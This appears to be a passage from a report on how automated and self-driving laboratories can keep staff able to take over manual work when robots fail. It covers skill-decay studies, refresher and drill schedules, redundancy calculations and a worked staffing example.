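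A laboratory can easily make its tests less predictable. The assessor can draw the fault from a long list that includes some dull ones, and choose a random day within a given month. Some test sessions should contain no fault at all, so that staff can't pass by assuming the record is wrong. If the tests use practice samples and a copy of the log, a technician who makes the wrong decision ruins nothing valuable. A surprise test at two in the morning would be even more realistic, but it takes people away from real work, and staff may resent it.

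### How often to test

A person whose skill drops below the standard between tests may go unnoticed until at least the next test. If the laboratory tests every T months and the drop happens t months after a test, the laboratory finds out T − t months later at the earliest.

Suppose a laboratory sets its minimum standard halfway between the accuracy of an untrained person and that of a newly trained one. Based on Tatel's half-loss time, the average person who stops practising falls below this standard after about 6.5 months. With annual tests, that person would then work below the standard for 5.5 months without anyone noticing. If the robot is equally likely to fail on any day, a failure has a 46% chance of falling in those months.

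People lose skill at different speeds. The table shows how long four technicians' loss of skill would go unnoticed, assuming that they don't practise and that taking a test doesn't refresh the skill.

| Falls below the standard after | Unnoticed with annual tests | Unnoticed with tests every six months | Unnoticed with tests every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 months | 4 months | 1 month |
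| 5 months | 7 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| 6.5 months | 5.5 months | 5.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 10 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |

Testing twice a year instead of once would help the average technician somewhat, but only because the six-month test also counts as practice. Without that practice, the average technician, who barely passes at six months, would fall below the standard two weeks later. With a test every three months, no one could stay below the standard unnoticed for more than three months.

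The laboratory can also set the pass mark above the level it needs, so that people who pass can lose some skill before the next test and still be competent. By Tatel's estimates, the average person who doesn't practise would have to beat the minimum accuracy by 1.18 standard deviations to still just meet it after a year, by 0.72 after six months and by 0.48 after three months. This doesn't work when the pass mark is already nearly perfect, such as 26 steps out of 27, but the laboratory could tighten the time limit or the tolerance on volumes instead.

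The laboratory also needs a margin for the time retraining takes. In an example from Gan and Gan, people lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. They would have to start about 37% above the minimum to stay above it until the training helped.

These figures are all averages, and the airway study shows how much individuals can differ. All 56 trainees had met the same strict standard, but five months later 16 of them no longer did. An annual test would not have detected their decline for at least another seven months. If the same odds applied to laboratory staff, two technicians on a night shift would both still meet the standard about 51% of the time, and neither would about 8% of the time, assuming their losses are independent.

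Loke and colleagues couldn't predict who would fall below the standard. Whether trainees still passed was not significantly related to their year of training, their scores before the course and on the first test, or whether they had needed extra practice. With only 56 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a manager who tests only the staff who seem weakest would probably miss some of those who need retraining.

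Recent practice is a better guide to competence than seniority. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. Oskar and colleagues review a 2019 study of 44 emergency physicians, led by Gillett, in which those who inserted at least three breathing tubes a year, or supervised at least five insertions, tended to do well on a skills test.

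A laboratory with limited time could use its logbook to decide whom to test most often. Everyone would take the manual test once a year, and anyone who had not worked by hand in the past three months would take it every quarter. Recent recruits should also take it every quarter, even if they did very well in training, because most of the evidence of rapid decay comes from people who had just learned a skill.

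## Refresher training and drills

A yearly test can show that a technician can no longer prepare a plate by hand, but by then the skill may have been below standard for months. Employers use refreshers to bring people's skills back up before they fall that far. Klostermann and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and concluded that even minor refreshers reduce the loss of complex mental skills. They note that periodic refreshers are compulsory in some high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear power and shipping, but not in others. The chemical industry has no comparable standard, according to Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*

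### Kinds of refresher

| Refresher | What people do | Example at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Repeat the task, often with instructions at hand | Prepare several practice plates with the written method open |
| Skill test | Do the task without help, as if it counted | Prepare one plate from memory while a colleague scores it |
| Demonstration | Watch someone else do the task | Watch an experienced colleague prepare a plate |
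| Mental rehearsal | Go through the task without doing it | Write out the order of the reagents and the waiting times, then check them |

There is a good argument for using tests in refresher training, although practice is the more obvious choice. In many experiments, students who took a test on what they had studied remembered it better later than students who studied it again. Psychologists call this the testing effect. One explanation is that the effort of recalling something strengthens the memory of it. Another is that a test resembles the situation in which people later need the knowledge. Most of these experiments used verbal material, and the results for complex skills are inconsistent.

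Mental rehearsal, also called symbolic rehearsal, is the cheapest option because it uses no reagents and people can do it anywhere. It seems to work best for mental tasks and sequences of actions.

### Starting up a simulated plant

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany compared most of these methods using a simulated waste-water plant. They chose the start-up procedure, which is dangerous in real plants, because operators seldom carry it out. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the US Chemical Safety Board urged plants to take special care when restarting, because many activities happen at once and people run many automatic systems by hand (cited in Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019, *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*).

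*Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) reports two experiments with 68 people each. In the first, one group practised the start-up again and another was tested on carrying it out, which the paper calls a "skill demonstration". Both groups kept the skill, though the test took more mental effort. In the second, one group rehearsed the procedure mentally and another answered questions about it. Both groups still knew the procedure afterwards but had become moderately worse at carrying it out.

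Frank and Kluge then compared practice, a skill test and mental rehearsal directly, in three experiments with 80 engineering students each. The students first trained for two hours. They explored the simulation twice, started up the plant four times with a manual, and then did it four times without help. A week later, three of the four groups had a refresher of about half an hour:

- The practice group started up the plant four more times and could consult the manual.
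- Students in the test group made a single attempt, alone with the experimenter. Their instructions explained that a small town depended on them for its water and that they had only one chance.
- The rehearsal group did not run the simulation. They wrote out the steps, put scrambled steps in order, looked for errors in a faulty sequence and labelled the valves on a picture of the screen. Then they marked their own answers.

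A week later, all the students started up the plant without help, and the researchers scored their first attempt. The students also had to record the level of one tank every 50 seconds.

Each experiment used a different version of the task. In the first, students carried out 13 steps in a fixed order. In the second, they carried out the 13 steps and then chose between two sets of further steps, depending on a temperature. In the third, they carried out the 13 steps while watching another tank, and adjusted a valve and a heater when that tank became too full or too empty. The table shows their mistakes as a share of all possible mistakes.

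| Task | Possible mistakes | Practice | Skill test | Mental rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 15 | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Order depends on a temperature | 19 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 21 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

On the fixed-order task, the average student made about four mistakes after refresher practice and eight without a refresher. At the end of training, the groups had made between 11% and 27% of the possible mistakes. Comparing the end-of-training scores with the later ones exaggerates the loss of skill, because the earlier scores come from each student's best of four attempts and the later ones from a first attempt after a break. This doesn't affect the comparison between groups.

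With all three experiments pooled, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and those who practised made fewer than those who took the test. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. Testing and mental rehearsal were about equally effective. The results of the individual experiments are less clear, because each group had only about 20 students. On the temperature task, for example, the overall advantage of a refresher could be due to chance.

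The testing effect did not appear. Colleagues suggested to Frank and Kluge that it may be more likely with static material than with a process that changes while people work on it. The design of the experiments may also explain the result. The practice group started up the plant four times and the test group only once, so the groups also differed in how much they repeated the task. The practice group could also look up any step they had forgotten, while students who forgot a step during the test may have had no chance to relearn it.

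The results of the temperature task look different when measured by how much purified gas the students produced. The test group averaged 160 litres and the practice group 106, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had rehearsed mentally averaged less than one litre, and those with no refresher averaged 19 litres. At the end of training, every group had averaged more than 350 litres. The rehearsal group made no more mistakes than the test group, but it used almost all of the four minutes allowed, so most of its students probably ran out of time before any gas came out. Mental rehearsal may help people remember what to do but not keep them fast enough to do it in time.

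On the task with two sequences, the practice group produced 294 litres, compared with 159 after the test, 157 after mental rehearsal and 44 without a refresher. Frank and Kluge think that people can learn to divide their attention only by doing the whole task. They suggest that testing helps most when the main difficulty is remembering the steps, and that practice helps most when the main difficulty is attending to several things at once.

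They conclude that no single method is best. A skill test might be the most worthwhile because it takes less time, they say, but it may lead to more start-up mistakes and a higher workload. For a laboratory with irreplaceable samples, the extra mistakes probably matter more than the time saved. A session could also combine the methods, with an unaided first attempt, a check against the written method, and then a few more plates. The first attempt would show what people had forgotten, and the check and extra practice would correct it.

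### A refresher before a stressful start-up

People who take over from a failed machine may be under stress, for example because anxious managers are watching. To study the effect of stress, Kluge, Silbert and their colleagues gave the fixed-order task to 76 engineering students. One week after training, about half of the students practised the start-up four times, while the others had no refresher. Two weeks after training, the researchers put about half of each group under stress just before the final start-up.

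The stressful part was a mock job interview and mental arithmetic, counting backwards in steps of 17, which together took ten minutes. Two people in white coats watched coldly, gave no feedback and filmed the student. The other students did similar tasks without an audience or a camera. Saliva samples showed that the stress hormone cortisol rose sharply in the students who had been watched but not in the others.

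| Group | Gas produced at the first attempt (litres) | Tank readings recorded (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Refresher, no stress | 257 | 3.00 |
| Refresher, stress | 276 | 2.42 |
| No refresher, no stress | 127 | 2.05 |
| No refresher, stress | 150 | 1.55 |

The refresher roughly doubled production at the first attempt. Stress did not clearly affect production, but students under stress recorded fewer tank readings, and the refresher did not prevent this. Kluge and colleagues suggest that people under stress concentrate on their main task and have less attention left for anything else. A technician under stress might pipette every well correctly but forget to write down when the incubation started. Laboratories should therefore include record-keeping and other side tasks in refreshers, even though the pipetting seems more important.

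The stress came before the start-up, and the students knew that nothing real depended on their performance. Stress during the task, with valuable samples at risk, could do more harm.

The students started up the plant five times in this final session. From the third attempt on, the groups no longer differed significantly in how much gas they produced. An attempt lasts at most three minutes, so the students without a refresher had caught up or nearly caught up within about ten minutes. Among students who started under stress, those without a refresher still averaged 277 litres over the last two attempts, compared with 335 for those with one. With about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of that size.

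A refresher therefore matters most when technicians have to get the method right on the first attempt. If the samples can wait for a quarter of an hour, technicians could instead practise the method two or three times with coloured water, but there is no time for this when a plate will spoil within minutes.

The students also took a test of what they knew about the procedure. Those who had a refresher scored about the same as those who had not, although the two groups had performed very differently at the first start-up. They took the test after all five start-ups, which had probably reminded everyone of the steps. Still, a laboratory should not rely on written questions to find out who can do the work.

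### From students to working technicians

Frank and Kluge warn that their results apply to people who had just learned the task and to gaps of a few weeks. Technicians who take over from a robot may have years of experience and a gap of many months, so some of the findings are less useful for them.

Practice with instructions at hand is probably better than no refresher for technicians too, since it led to fewer mistakes in all three versions of the task. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The students had started up the plant only eight times in training, apart from exploring the simulation, so four more attempts increased their practice by half. They were probably still learning the task as well as refreshing it. Half an hour adds almost nothing to the practice of someone who prepared plates by hand for six years, but it may be enough to bring back what they once knew.

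The experiments also can't show how long a refresher's benefit lasts, because the students took the final test only a week later. It may fade within months, as most of the benefit of extra correct runs did for US Army cannon crews.

Vogel and colleagues tested refreshers closer to real working conditions. In one experiment, 24 trainee chemical technicians used a virtual reality simulation to refresh the skills they would need in an emergency. Afterwards they made fewer errors, performed better and responded faster. Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge (2025) report that the experiment took place at Merck KGaA in *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!*, a German report on the same project. In one scenario, a production container is about to explode.

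The results are encouraging, but the group was small, and the trainees improved in simulated emergencies, so part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulation. Trainees are also still learning their trade, so the experiment can't show how well the method works for people who learned the trade ten years ago.

The German report also describes never-skilling, in which workers never learn a skill at all. An earlier part of the project found that skill loss in chemical production comes mainly from less direct contact with the plant, and that younger workers often have no chance to get that contact. They need full training before refreshers can help.

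### Short sessions or long ones

A laboratory that can spare two hours a year per technician could hold one two-hour session a year or a half-hour session each quarter. Suppose that either kind of session brings people back to their level at the end of training, and that they then lose accuracy at the average rate Tatel estimated. Just before the next session, the average technician would be 0.48 standard deviations below that level with quarterly sessions and 1.18 below it with yearly ones. If the robot is equally likely to fail on any day, the expected loss on the day it fails is about 0.37 standard deviations with quarterly sessions and 0.73 with yearly ones.

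This comparison depends on a half-hour session being long enough. It may be for a short, well-defined method, since the students without a refresher caught up within a few attempts. The microsurgery students who had not sewn for a year also regained their speed by their second test, but their technique still lagged, so some aspects of a skill may need longer.

According to the Bjorks' theory, people also gain less from each session when sessions are frequent, because they are practising what they can still recall easily. But if the laboratory waits until they have forgotten a lot, the robot could fail while they are out of practice. The best interval is therefore probably the longest one that keeps people above the standard the laboratory needs.

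The theory also implies that the interval between refreshers can grow, because each successful session should slow later forgetting. New recruits could refresh a method after one month, then after three, then after six, as long as their first attempt at each session is still good enough. Frank and Kluge used only one refresher, so their experiments don't test a schedule like this.

Longer sessions also have advantages. Four short sessions take more setup time than one long one, and they need four sets of reagents and four gaps in the rota. Some skills also take more than half an hour to practise. A realistic takeover, in which technicians have to find a fault, reconstruct the record, finish the plate and hand it back, could take a whole morning. Short sessions suit individual steps that people forget quickly, and an occasional long session lets them practise putting the steps together.

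### How to choose an interval

Tatel's equation for accuracy can give a first estimate of how often to refresh a skill. Let D be the largest drop in the average score that the laboratory will accept, in standard deviations. Setting the predicted loss equal to D and solving for the number of months, t, gives:

0.25 + 0.08t = D

t = (D − 0.25) ÷ 0.08

If the laboratory accepts a drop of 0.5, t is 0.25 ÷ 0.08, or about three months. A drop of 0.75 would take a little over six months, and a drop of 1 a little over nine.

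These answers are sensitive to the 0.25, which may be only a side effect of fitting a straight line. If so, and the monthly rate is right, a drop of 0.5 would take more than six months instead of three. The formula gives no usable interval for a drop of 0.25 or less.

The formula describes the average person, but people vary. Suppose newly trained technicians average 80 points on a manual test, with a standard deviation of 5, and the laboratory needs everyone to score at least 70. For the table, suppose also that scores follow a bell curve and that the standard deviation stays the same.

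| Time since training or a full refresher | Average score | Technicians scoring at least 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 98% |
| 1 month | 78.4 | 95% |
| 3 months | 77.6 | 94% |
| 6 months | 76.4 | 90% |
| 12 months | 74.1 | 79% |

The average stays well above 70 throughout the first year, but by the end of it one technician in five would be below the standard. The laboratory would need a refresher about every six months to keep 90% of the team above the standard, and about every five or six weeks to keep 95% above it.

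The real interval should be shorter still, because the spread in performance probably grows as some people forget faster than others. In Frank and Kluge's fixed-order experiment, students without a refresher made anywhere from none to 87% of the possible mistakes after two weeks.

How quickly people lose accuracy also varies by task, so a laboratory can't know in advance the rate for its own method. It can find out by scoring everyone's first attempt in each refresher, before they practise. If nearly everyone still meets the standard after three months, the laboratory can try four or five. If several people fail, it should shorten the interval. The scoring takes no additional sessions, and after a year or two the laboratory would have its own figures for each method.

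### Drills for teams

Technicians practise every task themselves in an individual refresher, but in a real takeover they may divide the work, with one pipetting while the other reads the log. Researchers know much less about how teams lose skill than about how individuals do. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024) searched the literature from 2012 to mid-2024 and found 67 papers on skill loss in individuals and three on teams.

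Eighty-one students, in 27 teams of three, trained on a computer simulation of an explosion on an oil rig. Players put out fires, treat and rescue survivors, and shut off oil valves. They can score up to 600 points in a ten-minute mission. In team missions, one student controlled the rig workers, one the helicopters and one the boats. In solo missions, each student controlled all three. The students trained for five hours over two days, alternating between solo and team missions, and returned after an average of 73 days.

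Seventeen teams started the return session with a solo mission and ten with a team mission. The order made a large difference to the team scores.

| Score | End of training | First mission of this kind after the gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, after a solo mission | 234 | 199 | 35 |
| Team, with no warm-up | 207 | 114 | 93 |
| Solo, with no warm-up | 114 | 60 | 54 |
| Solo, after a team mission | 123 | 69 | 54 |

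Ten minutes of solo practice cut the team's loss by more than half, but ten minutes of team practice did not improve the students' solo scores. Arthur and colleagues explain that students practised all three team roles in a solo mission but only their own in a team mission.

The solo practice came after the gap, so it worked as a warm-up and can't show that practising alone every month would preserve a team's skill. The teams that did badly had no warm-up, and doing a different team mission first might have worked just as well as solo practice. The researchers had not set out to test the order of the missions, and they call for replication. Only ten teams began with a team mission, and all were made up of students who did not work together outside the experiment.

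The length of the gap also mattered. Gaps ranged from 40 to 169 days, and performance at the first mission fell by an additional 0.6 points for each extra day, or about 18 points a month. This is a considerable loss, since many scores at the end of training were between 100 and 250.

Arthur and colleagues measured how well people did the task but not how well they communicated. In experiments by Cooke and others (2013), teams controlling a simulated drone lost some coordination after ten weeks or less, though they soon recovered it. Cooke's group concluded that a team's loss depends more on how its members interact than on their individual ability. Practising individually would therefore do little for coordination.

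Both findings fit a drill in which each technician first prepares part of a plate and fills in the log alone, and the team then takes over a half-finished plate together. Solo practice also helps when shift partners change, since technicians who know the whole method can step into either role. Where one person can't do the whole job alone, it may be enough to show people what their colleagues do. Marks and colleagues (2002) found that teams built a shared understanding equally well whether they watched demonstrations of the other roles or practiced them. This supports using demonstrations to teach people about a colleague's job, but doesn't show that watching maintains a manual skill.

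Refreshers can also target teamwork. In their second experiment, Vogel and colleagues ran three short, game-like sessions with 45 people during normal work at a chemical company. Participants used teamwork skills more afterwards and were more aware of them. Because the experiment compared people before and after the sessions, the gains could have come partly or wholly from being asked about teamwork. The results also don't show whether these teams would handle a breakdown better.

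Laboratories also have to decide whether to announce drills in advance. Notice does less harm in a drill than in a test, because technicians who read the method the evening before are refreshing their knowledge of it. The organiser can announce only the date, so that technicians still have to work out which wells the robot has filled.

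## A plan for keeping an automated laboratory able to work by hand

Refreshers, tests and drills take staff away from research, so a laboratory has to decide which manual skills are worth keeping. The choice depends on how often its machines fail, what people have to do when that happens, and whether there is another way to cope that takes less staff time.

### How often automated laboratories need people

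Most of the published evidence comes from self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses the next experiment from the results so far and robots carry it out. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, recommend reporting how long such a system has run without help and how long with it. In their own reactor, which carries out chemical reactions in tiny droplets, one ingredient degraded within two days, so someone had to make a fresh batch that often. With that help, the reactor could run for a month without stopping or needing to be cleaned.

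The reactor was reliable, but someone had to do the same small piece of chemistry about 15 times a month. In most published studies, such reactors have run for only hours, though many could in theory run indefinitely if someone kept supplying the ingredients.

People also look after the robots. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) lists refilling liquids, checking that items are in the right place, teaching the robots and troubleshooting. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) describes an autonomous laboratory where people still cleaned the equipment, replaced supplies and dealt with hardware faults. They later obtained two more of the target materials by regrinding samples themselves and heating them to a higher temperature. Staff who do the maintenance know the equipment well, but it gives them no practice at preparing a plate.

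AEgIS, an antimatter experiment at CERN, is one of the few laboratories that have published logs of their faults. *TALOS (Total Automation of LabVIEW Operations for Science)* (2024) reports that the experiment's control system took measurements for about 552 hours during a 35-day campaign in 2022, mostly on nights and weekends. Interruptions took up about 66 hours, or 7.9% of the campaign. Some had causes outside the experiment, and the software responded to minor faults by retrying. The log therefore shows how much time the experiment lost, but not how often anyone had to step in.

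*Engineering End-to-End Remote Labs using IoT-based Retrofitting* (2024) reports the daily status of two teaching experiments run over the internet. Over 123 days, one worked fully on 106 days, partly on 8 and not at all on 9. The other worked fully on 101 days, partly on 12 and not at all on 10. One outage lasted nearly a week. If a laboratory's main robot were out of action as often as the more reliable experiment, it would be down for about 27 days a year. The comparison is loose because these experiments are simple and have no AI planner or liquid handlers.

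Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026), in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, find that most laboratory robots still follow fixed scripts and have little ability to handle errors. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about "dark laboratories", which are meant to run for long periods and handle faults themselves.

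AI systems may help robots recover from errors. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that diagnoses robots' mistakes in simulated chemistry tasks and suggests corrections. Task success rose by 4 to 16 percentage points under the model's supervision. *AI for Science in Space* points out that a useful recovery must also leave the samples uncontaminated and correctly identified. For example, a robot that picks up a dropped vial and carries on may fail to do either.

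A count of stoppages leaves out failures that nobody notices. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) distinguishes explicit failures, in which a device reports an error, from implicit ones, in which it keeps running but produces invalid results, for example because its calibration has drifted. A trained person in the room might notice a leak or odd behaviour that a scientist watching a dashboard would miss. *AEGIS* (2026) warns that in a self-driving laboratory, bad data from one run also distort the choice of later experiments. Manual skill can help before anything stops, because a technician who regularly prepares a plate by hand can compare the results with the robot's.

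### What laboratories have planned for

I found no policy in this literature for continuing an automated research laboratory's work by hand, though some laboratories may have unpublished ones. The published designs mostly make the robot stop and wait for a person.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes software that calls for a person when the same fault happens twice in a row, even if it would normally retry after that type of fault. A technician has to complete the setup at the robot's own computer before any chemistry starts. If the program crashes during a series of experiments, it restarts with the robot in an error state so that the robot doesn't continue from an outdated record. This removes one cause of bad takeovers, but it doesn't help people who find the robot stopped and the samples half prepared.

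*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, recommends that people who understand an experiment take responsibility for each autonomous run, approve its plans and code in advance, and consider how to detect and contain spills and shut down safely. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes deliberately introducing faults, such as a displaced plate or a slipping gripper, and comparing three responses: stopping safely, trying again, and going back to an earlier state. A laboratory could use the same tests to find out when finishing by hand would work better.

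People can also step in by remote control when an automated process fails. Self-driving laboratories often presuppose near-perfect automation, according to Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*. In their study, people steered a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching video from a camera on its wrist. They had to finish moving a vial that the robot had left halfway, put a missing vial holder in place, and pick up a fallen vial. They tended to be faster when the controls for tilting the arm were separate from those for moving it, though the study was small and exploratory.

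Remote control could let an expert help from home, and it keeps people away from hazardous materials. But it works only while the robot arm, the camera and the network do. Steering the arm is another rarely used skill that staff would have to practise.

### Sorting functions by what their failure requires

A laboratory can start its plan by listing everything the automation does and what has to happen if each function fails. Some failures require only a safe stop. Others also require staff to preserve the samples, usually by moving them somewhere cold. Sometimes people have to continue the work by hand, because stopping would ruin something valuable. The table sorts the functions of an invented laboratory.

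| Automated function | What its failure requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heated chemical reactor | Safe stop | The reaction could overheat, and staff can repeat it later |
| Mobile robot that carries samples | Safe stop | It could block an exit or hit someone |
| AI system that plans experiments | Safe stop | The robots can finish the current batch and wait |
| Chromatography measurements | Preserve the samples | They keep for three days in a refrigerator |
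| Robotic freezer store | Preserve the samples | Another freezer can hold them |
| Plate preparation | Continue by hand | A half-treated plate spoils within 40 minutes |
| Feeding cell cultures | Continue by hand | The cells deteriorate without fresh medium |
| Sample tracking | Continue by hand | A result is useless if nobody knows which sample it came from |

Mobile robots also need a safe stop because of the risk of fire. A fire near one could be more severe because its lithium batteries are flammable (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Chemist Eye*).

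The right response also depends on how long the failure lasts. Samples that keep for three days can wait if the instrument will be working again the next day. If the repair takes a week, someone has to measure them by hand or send them elsewhere. After the attack on Synnovis, testing took about ten weeks to return to normal capacity. A laboratory should therefore work out what each function would need after an hour, a day and a month.

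Changing the process can remove the need for a manual skill. If a laboratory replaces a reagent that spoils within 40 minutes with one that tolerates a night in the refrigerator, staff can store a half-treated plate instead of finishing it by hand. Such a change can save many hours of practice a year, so it's worth looking for one before training anyone.

Stopping machines and storing samples also take skill. Staff need to know how to stop each machine without its software, which samples must not freeze, and what to write on a plate so that a colleague can continue later. Everyone should learn these short tasks, because whoever is nearest has to do them. The laboratory also needs enough cold storage for everything that might be in progress at once.

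### Ranking the remaining skills

If a laboratory still has more manual tasks than its staff can practise after this sorting, it should rank them first by harm, putting danger to people ahead of lost samples, and lost samples ahead of delay.

How much skill staff need in advance also depends on how soon a task must start. If it must start within the hour, the laboratory relies on whoever is on site and on what they can do at the first attempt. If it can wait until tomorrow, staff can read the method, practise on dummy samples or call in an expert first.

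Expected decay mainly affects how much practice a skill needs. A skill that fades quickly needs frequent practice, which is worthwhile only if losing the skill would do serious harm. The laboratory can use the US Army's ten questions to make a first estimate of how fast each skill will fade, until it has scores from its own refreshers.

### How many people should hold each skill

Suppose each person with a skill, whom the laboratory calls a holder, has a 0.6 chance of being available when the robot fails. Each is then unavailable with probability 0.4. If absences are independent, the chance that all n holders are unavailable is 0.4 multiplied by itself n times, so:

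chance of at least one holder = 1 − 0.4ⁿ

Some tasks need two people. To get the chance that at least two are available, subtract the chance that exactly one is:

chance of at least two holders = 1 − 0.4ⁿ − n × 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ⁻¹

| Number of holders | At least one available | At least two available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 3 | 94% | 65% |
| 4 | 97% | 82% |
| 5 | 99% | 91% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 96% |

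Having three people who hold a skill is therefore reasonable for a task that one person can do, but it gives only about a two-in-three chance of having both people for a task that needs two.

Absences aren't independent, because people go on holiday at the same time and catch the same illnesses. Suppose each person's chance of being available falls to 0.2 on one day in ten and is slightly above 0.6 on other days, so the average is still 0.6. With four holders, the chance that nobody is available rises from 2.6% to about 5.5%.

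People who are available may also have lost the skill. In the study of emergency airway surgery, 71% of trainees still met the standard five months after their last test. If each of four holders had the same 71% chance of still being competent, the chance of having at least one who is both available and competent would fall from 97% to 89%. Training a fifth person would raise it to 94%, but keeping the original four in practice would restore it to 97%. A laboratory should therefore refresh its existing holders' skills before training new ones.

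If the laboratory picks two of its eight staff at random for each night shift, and four of the eight are holders, there is a 79% chance that at least one holder is on duty. If it puts one holder in every pair, there is always one on duty unless that person is ill. The only drawback is less freedom in arranging shifts.

The holders should include people who did the task by hand for years, because they probably need less practice to keep the skill. They should also include some newer staff, so that the skill doesn't disappear when the older ones retire. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who supervise AI agents to protect their attention. In a laboratory, rotation could also give each holder a regular turn at manual work.

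### Equipment, procedures and newcomers

Staff who maintain the manual skills need working equipment that doesn't depend on the failed system. The laboratory should calibrate its hand pipettes on the same schedule as its robots and use them in every refresher, which will reveal missing parts. It also needs a stock of hand pipette tips, since those made for a liquid handler often don't fit. If reagents arrive in cartridges that only the machine can open, staff need some in ordinary bottles as well. They should rotate these bottles into daily work before the reagents expire.

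Some automated steps have no direct manual equivalent. A machine may dispense a few billionths of a litre, far less than a hand pipette can measure. The laboratory then has to develop a manual version that uses larger volumes and check in advance that its results are comparable to the machine's. Otherwise, scientists may be unable to combine the manual results with earlier ones.

Staff should revise the written manual method whenever they change the robot's method, and print it with a date and version number. People tend to go back to older habits after a long gap, so the printed copy should mark recent changes.

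Newcomers should learn to work by hand before they use the robot, because they have no earlier skill for a refresher to restore. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study in which high school students solved more mathematics problems with an AI tutor but, after losing access, scored lower than classmates who had never used it. The paper also lists rules that some institutions use to keep people involved. Staff may have to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access, or commit to their own judgement before they consult it. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

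A laboratory could similarly withhold access to the robot until a newcomer passes the manual test that holders take each year. Twenty practice plates at 24 minutes each would take eight hours, a small part of most people's training. Newcomers should also do the other automated tasks by hand a few times, including those they will never hold, so they know what a normal result looks like.

### A worked example

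In this invented example, a laboratory has eight staff and automates plate preparation, cell feeding and chromatography. Staff might have to take over four tasks when the automation fails.

| Task | Harm if nobody can do it | Time available | Expected decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the machines and store the samples | Injury, or loss of everything in progress | Minutes | Slow, because there are few steps |
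| Finish a half-treated plate | Loss of irreplaceable samples | 40 minutes | Moderate |
| Feed the cell cultures | Loss of three months' work | Six hours | Fast for the rules that keep microbes out |
| Run the chromatography instrument without the robot | A delay | Three days | Fast, because the procedure is complicated and rare |

All eight people learn to stop the machines and store the samples. Finishing the plate needs two people because one person would take 24 minutes, and even with a good log, only about 15 minutes would be left once they knew what the robot had done. Feeding the cells and running the instrument each need one person.

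The laboratory chooses a practice schedule for each task:

- **Stopping and storing:** everyone does a 15-minute drill each quarter.
- **Plates:** each holder does a half-hour refresher each quarter, a one-hour test each year and a two-hour team drill each year.
- **Cells:** each holder spends an hour each quarter feeding spare dishes, which staff then keep warm to see whether microbes have got in, and takes a one-hour test each year.
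- **Chromatography:** each holder practises for two hours each quarter and takes a two-hour test each year.

| Task | Holders | People needed | Chance that enough are available | Hours a year for each holder | Hours a year for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and store | 8 | 1 | 99.9% | 1 | 8 |
| Finish a plate | 6 | 2 | 96% | 5 | 30 |
| Feed the cells | 4 | 1 | 97% | 5 | 20 |
| Run chromatography | 3 | 1 | 94% | 10 | 30 |
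| **Total** | | | | | **88** |

Observing and scoring the tests takes another 16 hours, which brings the plan's total to 104 hours a year. If eight full-time staff work 1,600 hours each, that is 0.8% of their time. Preparing practice samples, calibrating the pipettes and revising the methods will add to this, but even twice the total would be under 2%.

The time required is small, but the chances in the table are optimistic because they assume that absences are independent and that every holder still has the skill. The 0.6 must also count only people who can reach the bench in time. That could include people at home for the cells, which can wait six hours, but probably not for the plate, so the laboratory would have to plan its night rota around the six people who hold the plate skill.

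In this example, chromatography is the hardest skill to justify because it takes 36 of the 104 hours, including the time for scoring, and protects against the least harm.

### When to let a skill go

A laboratory can give up a manual skill if it has another way to cope with a breakdown. It might buy a second machine, send samples to another laboratory, or accept that work will stop until someone repairs the fault. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need little or no reserve of human skill if it can safely delay a decision, suspend the service, or get independent expertise in time.

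If an hour of staff time costs $60, the 36 hours a year spent keeping up chromatography cost $2,160. Suppose the robot breaks down for more than three days once a year, leaving 50 samples to measure, and an outside laboratory charges $25 for each. Sending them out would cost $1,250. Two such breakdowns a year would raise that to $2,500, about the same as keeping the skill once the laboratory counts the hours staff would spend running the samples by hand. If the samples can safely wait a week, halting may be cheaper than either.

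A second machine makes sense when breakdowns are frequent and the work can't wait. If each machine is out of action 7.3% of the time, as the better teaching experiment was, and the failures are independent, the laboratory will have no working machine for about two days a year instead of 27. A second machine protects against a fault in one of them, such as a broken gripper, but both can fail at once if they share a scheduler, power supply or software update. In the remote teaching laboratory, one fault in the video software made the experiments appear offline. A second machine also wouldn't protect against an attack like the one on Synnovis.

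The laboratory has to test its alternative as it would test a manual skill. It could send a batch of practice samples to the outside laboratory once a year and measure how long the results take and how closely they match its own. It also needs an agreement in advance, because the outside laboratory may have no spare capacity or use a different method.

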